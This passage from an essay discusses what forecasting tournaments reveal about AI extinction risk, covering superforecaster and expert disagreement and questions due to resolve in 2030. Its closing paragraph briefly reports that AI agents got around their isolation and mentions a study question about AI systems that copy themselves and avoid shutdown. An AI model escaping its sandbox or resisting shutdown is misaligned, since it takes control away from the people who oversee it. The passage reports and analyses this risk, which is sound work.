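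We also can't pick out the better forecasters and adopt their view of the risk, because the Forecasting Research Institute found essentially no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about extinction. More forecasting skill might not help either. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters on its standard test by 2026, but these systems also have no record of takeovers to learn from. Humanity's survival so far doesn't show which of the two groups is right, since someone who put the risk at 3 percent for the whole century and someone who put it at 0.38 percent would both have been nearly certain that we would still be here.

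The next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent. The answer will mostly add evidence about the speed of progress. The follow-up study's question about AI systems that copy themselves and avoid shutdown is closer to what the two sides disagree about. July's agents went part of the way toward this by getting around their isolation, but they mostly did not resist when people stopped them.
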